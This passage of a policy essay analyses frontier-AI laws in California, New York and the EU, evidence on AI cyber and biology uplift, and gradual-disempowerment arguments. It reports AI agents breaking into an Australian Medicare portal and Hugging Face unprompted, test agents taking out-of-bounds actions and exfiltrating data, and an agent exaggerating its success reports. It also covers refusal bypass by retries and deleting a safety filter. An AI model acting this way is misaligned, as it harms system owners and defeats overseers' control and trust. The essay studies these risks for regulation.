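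The penalties differ far more than the duties. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. California could seek $1 million per violation, which the same company takes in as revenue in less than half an hour. Few companies would change a release date to avoid a $1 million penalty, but the state penalties may still deter those that worry about their reputations or customers' reactions.

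### Which incidents developers must report

The states' reporting duty covers four types of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has happened. The second is someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, and the third is a developer losing control of a model. These two count only if at least one person dies or is injured as a result. The fourth, which requires no victim, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

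California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. In all three states, the deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The public will learn little from these reports, which are exempt from public records laws. Officials will publish yearly summaries with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality makes sense when a report describes an unfixed vulnerability, but less so a year after the developer has fixed it.

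A near miss can also go unreported. If police arrest someone who has used a model to make a pathogen but has not released it, the state laws probably do not require a report, because nobody has been hurt. Yet that case would be among the best evidence a government could have about the risk. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near-collisions, and AI regulators should want similar evidence.

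### Four harms under the same laws

| Harm | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| One death | Only if it followed a loss of control or interference with the weights | Report within 10 days if the model led to it, even indirectly |
| A million people each lose $500 | No, because the total is $500 million | Possibly, as serious harm to property |
| Slow loss of public trust | No | Developers may have to assess the risk, but probably have nothing to report |
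| A pathogen engineered with a model's help kills 1,000 people | Yes, if the model contributed materially | Yes |

If someone killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, the state laws would not require the developer to report the death, because nobody lost control of the model or stole it. The EU's Code would require a report if the developer knew, or suspected with reasonable likelihood, that its model had directly or indirectly led to the death.

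The EU's rule is broader but harder to apply. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in the EU and 10 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, for a total of 10,000 deaths. The developer would not hear about most of them, and for the rest it would have to judge whether the conversations made any difference. Reporting every death would overwhelm the regulator, but if the developer waited for proof, it would report almost none.

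A million losses of $500 add up to $500 million, half the states' $1 billion damage threshold, so the harm doesn't qualify however it came about. If each person lost $1,100 instead, the total would be $1.1 billion, and whether the harm qualified would depend on other clauses. A fraudster who directed the model would be providing human oversight, which takes the theft outside the definition. A thousand fraudsters working separately would cause a thousand incidents of about $1.1 million each, all far below the threshold. The fraud would have a good chance of qualifying only if the model ran all of it by itself, and even then a court might have to decide whether a million thefts over several months were a "single incident", a term the acts don't define.

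The state laws exclude loss of trust because it involves no deaths, no property damage, no single incident and none of the three listed acts. Even a complete collapse of public confidence in elections would not count unless it led to another harm that the laws cover.

The state laws fit the pathogen case best, but two clauses could still exclude it. The model must "materially contribute" to the deaths, and its help does not count if the same information was publicly available in a substantially similar form. Suppose the model combines steps published in 40 separate scientific papers into one clear protocol and corrects the attacker's mistakes. The developer could argue that all the information was already public. Prosecutors could reply that no public source offered the combined protocol or the corrections, which the attacker needed. The prosecutors' argument seems better, but a company may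 prefer the developer's argument when writing its risk assessment.

The state laws also apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. An attacker could kill just as many people using a downloaded model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the laws would not apply. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

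### The gap in the EU's definition

The EU's Code covers a broader range of risks from frontier models. It lists four systemic risks that every signatory must consider, including "harmful manipulation", in which someone uses a model to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include nonconsensual intimate images and risks to democratic processes, privacy, public mental health and economic security.

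This list is much closer to the one for platform risk assessments than to anything in the state laws. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. An older, cheaper image generator can fill a social network with fake photographs, so much of the feared damage to public trust may not qualify. Persuasion by chatbot is more likely to qualify, since experiments have found that larger models persuade people more effectively.

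The mismatch appears once something has gone wrong. The Code requires an initial report after a serious incident, and the deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
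| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

This list does not include harm to democracy or to society as a whole. Suppose a political group uses a frontier model to hold deceptive conversations with 5 million voters. The developer should have assessed this risk before release, but would have to report the campaign afterwards only if it fitted one of the listed categories, most likely the one on fundamental rights. The developer could argue that the group lied to voters without breaching any fundamental rights obligation.

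The report's format also makes gradual harms hard to report. Under the Code, a report includes the incident's start and end dates, the victims or affected group, and the chain of events that led to the harm. A company could provide most of these details for a manipulation campaign, but a gradual loss of trust has no start date and thousands of possible causes. Companies following the Code must therefore look for a kind of harm that they might never have to report.

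Adding "harm to society" to the list would not fix this, because no company would know when the 15 days began. It would work better to have developers report any coordinated attempt they detect to manipulate a large population with their models, whether or not it succeeded. They can observe signs of an attempt, such as thousands of linked accounts with the same hidden instructions, and regulators would not have to prove that anyone's trust had fallen.

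### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried a stricter law, SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024 and would have covered models trained with at least $100 million of computing power. Developers would have had to set up safety programmes before training began, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They would also have had to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", and the bill would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

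Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped SB 53, according to a later committee analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of that law. SB 53 still selects models by size and requires developers to publish, report and keep their promises. The main thing it dropped was the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

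The definition of harm narrowed in some ways and widened in others between SB 1047 and the final version of SB 53. SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million, and SB 53 raised it to $1 billion. For attacks on critical infrastructure, SB 1047 counted a series of cyberattacks as well as a single one, and included models that gave a human precise instructions. SB 53 dropped both provisions. But an earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law requires more than 50. That earlier version would also have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

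The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators later replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They dropped the ban on deployment, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the start date moved to January 2027.

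This history suggests that governments face more than a simple choice between targeting minor harms and targeting catastrophes. Two states chose to target catastrophes, then gave up most of their power to prevent them. Under SB 53, a developer may be able to release a model it has found dangerous without violating the law, provided that it publishes an honest assessment and its framework allows the release.

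### The case for a narrow threshold

If a law applies only above a set amount of training compute, companies can tell in advance whether it covers them, because they plan training runs months ahead and know how much computing power they will buy. If a law instead applied to any model "likely to harm society", every developer would be unsure whether it was covered, and the smallest would find legal advice hardest to afford.

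Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, generally oppose triggers based on a model's technical features. They would rather regulate how people use AI and the consequences of that use, but they accept technical triggers as a last resort if three conditions are met: a rule based on uses is impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

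Engineered pathogens come close to meeting all three conditions. Punishing an attacker after an epidemic is no substitute for preventing it, the epidemic could kill a great many people, and the developer can add safeguards before release. Loss of trust in elections fails the second condition because nobody has shown how much of it comes from AI, let alone from the largest models. By this test, a compute trigger is suitable for catastrophic misuse but poorly suited to most diffuse harm.

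A narrow definition also keeps the law out of most disputes about speech. Under SB 53, no official has to decide whether a picture misled voters or a satirist went too far. With a narrow definition, regulators have few enough companies to supervise closely.

### What a narrow threshold misses

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, and its accuracy changes over time. Wang and colleagues note that a compute threshold can miss small programs that spread misinformation while covering a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computing power. SB 53 would exclude the climate model because it applies only to general-purpose models, but it can still miss the small programs.

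More efficient training makes the problem worse. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same capability, a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 could have an equally dangerous successor that took 4 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2028. Both successors would fall outside the state laws. As companies spend more on training, the EU's lower threshold also covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. The Code's lead drafters cited estimates that it would apply to hundreds of models within a few years.

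Companies may also change their methods to avoid a technical rule. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops, which applied to one laboratory technique. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which alter genes at random and may be no safer. An AI developer could likewise stop training just below 10²⁶ operations and improve the model's answers by using more computation on each question, which the threshold doesn't count.

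Legislators can fix much of this without abandoning compute thresholds. A company knows its training compute before it has a model to test, so compute is a good way to decide who must run tests. Test results, such as whether a model can complete a simulated attack on a company's network, are a better guide to which safeguards the model needs. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, although the legislature would still have to adopt them.

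The single-incident clause is a more serious limitation. Kasirzadeh describes two ways harm could build up without any one model crossing a threshold. An attacker could combine several models that had each passed their safety tests, or widespread automation could gradually create a risk that no single system posed. The state laws do better than Anthropic's first policy, which she criticised, because they require a model only to contribute materially to a disaster, while that policy required it to be the direct cause. But the laws still require a single incident, so a thousand thefts by copies of the same model might never count together.

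A legislature could require developers to add up losses from the same cause over a year, much as SB 1047 counted a series of cyberattacks. The law would then cover large frauds without becoming vague, since investigators can count stolen money. The legislature could also write separate rules for other harms, so that the definition of a catastrophe would not need to include a child's death, for example. Didech's Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, proposed that frontier developers and large chatbot companies publish plans covering both public safety and child protection.

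Reporting could also have a lower threshold than prevention. Redesigning a model for every conceivable harm is expensive, but telling a regulator about ten deaths or a $100 million theft costs fairly little. Those reports would help legislators judge whether 50 deaths and $1 billion were sensible thresholds.

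## What is known about AI-enabled attacks and accidents

Nobody has publicly documented a catastrophe of the kind that frontier model laws define, so the evidence about that risk is indirect. Researchers test models' capabilities under controlled conditions, and investigators record smaller attacks and accidents. Neither kind of evidence measures the risk of a catastrophe, because a capable model does harm only if several other things happen.

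### From a capable model to actual harm

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this sequence the "Misuse Chain". Someone gets the capabilities they need and misuses them, the misuse injures people by some route, and then governments, companies and courts respond. Dividing the chain into smaller steps shows where policy can interrupt it:

| Step | Ways to interrupt it |
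|---|---|
| Getting access to a capable model | Vet customers, restrict risky accounts, keep the model's weights private |
| Planning the attack | Train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers |
| Carrying it out | Control other things the attacker needs, such as chemicals or authentic-looking accounts |
| Getting past the victim's defences | Fix software flaws, detect intrusions, slow the spread of harmful content |
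| After the harm | Trace and punish the attacker, measure the damage |

Measures at the first two steps also affect people who mean no harm. For example, when Anderljung and Hazell were writing, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict AI capabilities only when measures at other steps are not enough, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be targeted. A restriction also has to be hard for users to remove. People who downloaded early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

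If an attacker must succeed at every step, the overall chance of success is a product. Anterola and colleagues use this structure for cyberattacks:

p = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄

Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of getting access, 50% of making a workable plan, 10% of carrying it out and 20% of getting past the defences, with each chance applying only if the earlier steps have succeeded. The overall chance of success is then 0.9%. If AI made planning certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, to 1.8%. If AI instead raised the chance of carrying out the plan from 10% to 80%, the overall chance would rise eightfold, to 7.2%. AI therefore adds most to the risk when it helps with the step where attackers were most likely to fail.

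An attacker may have more than one way into a network. If two independent routes have a 30% and a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Blocking the first route completely still leaves a 20% chance. Safeguards are therefore most useful at steps attackers cannot bypass.

### What models can do to a computer network

The best recent evidence on cyberattacks comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building it, with help from a security firm, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, and this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results for three OpenAI models:

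| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both solved Zero Energy, one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) test networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

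The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In terms of the chain, AISI removed the obstacles of access, refusals and detection, and measured how well a model can plan and carry out an attack without them. The models did very well, but this result covers only one network.

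Tests on real software and hardware suggest that some targets are still too difficult for AI models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the firm's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

These results weaken one assumption in the estimate by Anterola and colleagues, that AI would give the most skilled attackers little help. A model that can break into a hardened network for $168 could do weeks of routine work for skilled attackers and let less skilled ones attempt attacks that were too difficult for them before. Nobody has yet rerun the estimate with the newer models.

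It is unclear how far the safeguards make up for this. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower. The risk also depends on how much help a single answer gives, since a long attack needs many.

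Limits on access to a dangerous capability also stop working once models with downloadable weights catch up. The AI Security Institute found that one such model, GLM-5.2, got as far through a 32-step simulated attack as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Another open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before it. If gaps of this size persist, keeping a dangerous capability behind a company's safeguards gives defenders several months to a year to prepare, which is useful if they spend that time fixing their systems.

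### What models can do for a novice in biology

Two controlled studies from February 2026 tested whether AI helps beginners with biology that could be misused. They reached rather different results.

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets of problems with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

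*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of its kind, in which 153 novices attempted hands-on tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with language models completed the core series of tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet. Across all the tasks pooled together, the success rate was about 1.4 times as high with the models, but the data were also consistent with no benefit.

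The second trial could have missed a large effect on completion, because the 5% and 7% amount to only four and five people. Its models were also from mid-2025. The two studies are reasonably consistent if AI helps a lot with knowledge and much less with laboratory skill, which is also how Anterola and colleagues describe the problem. An attack requires both, so a novice who is four times better at planning but still fails in the laboratory is not much more dangerous. That is a good reason to guard the physical steps. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their customers and orders, and a better language model would not help a buyer get past proper screening.

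### Attacks that have already happened

Criminals and governments use AI in attacks. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, although the model's reports of success were sometimes exaggerated or made up.

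These cases show that AI-assisted attacks occur, but not how common they are. A company can only report the misuse it detects on its own service, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with any developer.

National crime figures don't help much either. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, in about 860,000 complaints. The worldwide estimate that Anterola and colleagues used is $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They expected a public release of Claude Mythos Preview to add $68 billion, which would be a serious problem but too small to detect given the uncertainty about the total.

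In November 2026, Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the number of software flaws recorded that year had already passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited stayed at 1.4% while the total more than doubled. The number exploited has therefore apparently doubled too, from at most 700 in 2025 (1.4% of fewer than 50,000) to 1,400 in 2026 (1.4% of 100,000). It may rise further as attackers get round to the flaws recorded late in the year. Damage did not necessarily double, because one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than a thousand in obscure ones. The flaws also existed before anyone recorded them, and each one that a defender fixes first is one fewer for attackers to exploit.

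The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell a false alarm from a successful defence. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, by one estimate. On October 21 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and the Australian government took several of its sites offline.

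By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The danger may have been exaggerated, quick fixes and shutdowns may have prevented a disaster, or some attackers may have got in and still been unnoticed after five days. The lack of reports is consistent with all three explanations, and the precautions were a waste only if the danger was exaggerated.

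### Accidents without an attacker

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional, which leaves out accidents. In 2026, several AI agents (models that take actions on a computer by themselves) broke into real systems although nobody had asked them to.

The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from documents released to parliament. Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into the portal of another, which runs Medicare. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

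OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed the Australian agency on September 10 at a public inbox for security tips, and staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A few days later, ABC News reported a further case in *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

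The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident in July, during a test that gave an agent internet access and turned the cyber safeguards off. The agent proposed a malicious change to the code of a real open-source project. AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI then examined 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the tests (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). Monitoring mostly explains the difference between minutes and almost two months, and a safety rule could require it.

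The number of attacks depends partly on how many people want to do harm, but the number of accidents grows with the number of agent runs. Suppose one run in 100 million led to a break-in. A company with 2 billion runs should expect about 20 break-ins. Vetting customers would not prevent any of them, because the developer itself is running the agent. Testing agents on isolated computers would prevent many, and so would better defences at the target, which work the same way against criminals and research agents.

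### Which rules apply to these accidents

Existing hacking laws fit the Medicare breach badly because they generally punish people who meant to gain access, and OpenAI's staff had apparently meant only to have an agent research medical spending. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

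A civil suit would be possible in principle, but Albanese called the direct effects minor, so any damages would be small. Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for cases like this, in which a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one.

California's SB 53 probably did not require a report of the incident, because nobody died or was injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law also did not cover an earlier disclosure that OpenAI's models had escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering such incidents,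 because it has developers report serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, but OpenAI could argue that a minor breach outside the EU by an internal model doesn't qualify.

Australia plans to create a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm that reasonable steps would have prevented. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. This seems the right approach for AI agents, since prosecutors would not have to prove that a model or an engineer had a guilty mind. Much would depend on which steps count as reasonable. Leaving an agent on the open internet without safeguards and taking weeks to notice what it did would be a natural first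 example of failing to take them.

### Why a clean record says little about rare events

Language models have been widely used for about four years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, without a known AI-enabled catastrophe. That record alone does not show that the risk is low.

Statisticians have a simple rule for this. Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the one for which

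e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. With n = 4 it is 0.75 a year, or three catastrophes every four years. Four clean years can rule out a world in which such disasters are almost annual, and not much else:

| True yearly rate | Chance of four clean years |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 75% | 5% |

The bound of 0.75 is an upper limit, not evidence that the actual rate is close to it. But in the earlier comparison of safeguards with labels, the better purchase depended on whether the yearly chance of an attack was above 0.2%. It would take about 1,500 years without an attack to show, from the record alone, that the chance is lower than that.

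Even the bound of 0.75 assumes a constant rate, and the models have changed a great deal. If the rate instead doubled every year, starting at r, the four-year total would be r + 2r + 4r + 8r, or 15r. Setting that equal to 3 gives r = 0.2, so the upper bound is 1.6 for the fourth year and 3.2 for the fifth. If only models at least as capable as Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, could cause a catastrophe, the relevant record is about eight months long and the bound is 4.5 a year. Improving defences would lower the true rate, but a record with no catastrophes isn't enough to estimate by how much.

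Regulators can learn more by also counting events that could have become catastrophes but didn't. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied reactor incidents this way since 1979, estimating how close each came to damaging the core. If AI agents or attackers broke into 20 important systems a year, and investigators judged that one in 200 such break-ins would become a catastrophe, the implied rate would be 0.1 catastrophes a year, or one every ten years on average. The one-in-200 figure would be a judgement, but investigators could check it against 20 real cases a year instead of none. They would need to hear about those cases, including ones as minor as the Medicare breach.

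## Whether slow harms can add up to a catastrophe

Counting near misses makes sense if a catastrophe would be a single event. Some researchers think AI could instead cause one gradually, through many harms that each seem tolerable. If they are right, working on widespread minor harms is also working on catastrophic risk, and a government that watches only for severe attacks may miss the danger.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A "decisive" catastrophe happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent AI pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. An "accumulative" one begins with smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Either would be far worse than the dozens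 of deaths at which frontier model laws start to apply.

### Kasirzadeh's scenario

Her scenario takes place in 2040, when people rely on AI assistants for most things and even refrigerators are online. It unfolds as follows:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda pollute public debate until people can hardly argue from shared facts.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.
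3. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens constantly. People censor themselves and stop trusting institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and trade has split into American and Chinese blocs.
5. Routine data collection and discriminatory profiling wear away privacy and other rights.
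6. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out.
7. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to cooperate on the recovery. AI failures spread to hospitals and communications, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The trigger in step 6 is a severe attack that would probably kill many people even in a healthy society. The slow harms matter because they stop society from recovering, so they raise the severity of an attack more than its probability. The scenario therefore gives less support to the idea that small harms alone add up to a catastrophe, and some of its ingredients, such as engineered pathogens, are not small.

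Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, because scientists used those same connections to share data, and several countries had approved vaccines within a year. The claim that society could not recover is the least supported part of her argument. A weaker version that she also allows for, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe short of an existential one, is much easier to defend.

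### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any triggering event, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from two reasons why institutions serve people. People push them to, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour and consumers do about 70% of spending, so companies need both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, which limits the damage they can do before they die out. Kulveit and colleagues also point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive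 to citizens because they don't need citizens' taxes.

One objection is that states look after many people whose work they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who vote in large numbers. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and could redistribute income to people who lose their jobs.

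Neither example is a perfect test. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire, and Norway had strong democratic institutions long before it had oil. Still, the two examples suggest that economic dependence matters less where people already have secure political rights, which makes the argument more worrying for countries where they don't.

### What if AI could do the work?

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work. Companies that insist on human workers and close human oversight would then lose business to companies that don't.

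Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when people would still do well. Humanity and a population of AI systems divide the world's resources. Humans get a share x. The AI could produce a fraction θ of its full output without human help. If it does not care about people and they cannot hurt it, it accepts a deal only when

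1 − x > θ,

because otherwise it would do better alone. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them (x = 0.2) to live as well as they did before AI. A deal that leaves people better off is possible as long as θ is below 0.8. If the AI could manage 90% of its output alone, it would give up less than a tenth of the resources, and people would end up worse off than before AI existed. How powerful the AI is makes no direct difference in this condition. What matters is how much it still needs people.

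The model assumes that AI systems act on goals of their own. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that people will still own the capital even if nobody earns wages. Income would flow to the owners, and a government could tax any money AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, the result would be extreme inequality among humans. The post estimates that, if AI systems do what their owners want, every human losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

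Ownership may be a weaker protection than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its great wealth. In a comment on the paper's forum version (Kulveit 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*), Matthew Barnett drew a different lesson from the aristocracy's decline, which few people now regret. But most of the public eventually gained from that change, whereas most would lose under gradual disempowerment.

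The ownership objection still seems right about who would hold power, at least at first. Mohseni acknowledges that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. A legislature should care whether a machine or a billionaire made the decision, because taxes and competition law could work against a billionaire, even if the difference may matter little to a person with no income and no leverage.

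The argument about culture depends on the one about the economy. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that human audiences with money would still decide what succeeds. It also argues that people would see which habits left others worse off and avoid those habits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could discover psychological weaknesses faster than people learn to resist them.

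### Do the effects reinforce each other?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who lose economic power could recover it through politics, because influence in one area can be used to gain influence in another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape both policy and public attitudes. AI could act on such incentives more effectively than people do.

Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer depends on their taxes.

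Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both include only feedback that makes things worse, when people also notice what is happening and organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI differently, which would make a single worldwide decline less likely.

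This is a serious gap in both accounts, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The Luddites failed to stop the looms. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state with AI-controlled police and surveillance might suppress protests before they grew, and that countries that restrict AI could fall behind those that don't. Resistance makes a quiet loss of power less likely, but it could also turn violent, as Jedlička recognises.

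Slow change should also give people time to respond. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, this is a reason to leave much of the work until the problem is clearer and better AI could help. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by then people may have lost the means to correct course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful standard, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Kulveit's group makes a good case that AI could weaken ordinary people's influence, but the case that nobody could ever restore it is much weaker.

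### When small harms stop being additive

If harms are independent, the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. The accumulative argument depends on harms interacting, which they could do in at least three ways.

One is a threshold. Suppose a country's technicians can repair 100 hospital computer failures a week, and each failure does $1 million of harm before anyone repairs it:

| New failures per week | Harm from new failures | Unrepaired failures after a year |
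|---|---|---|
| 50 | $50 million | 0 |
| 90 | $90 million | 0 |
| 110 | $110 million | 520 |
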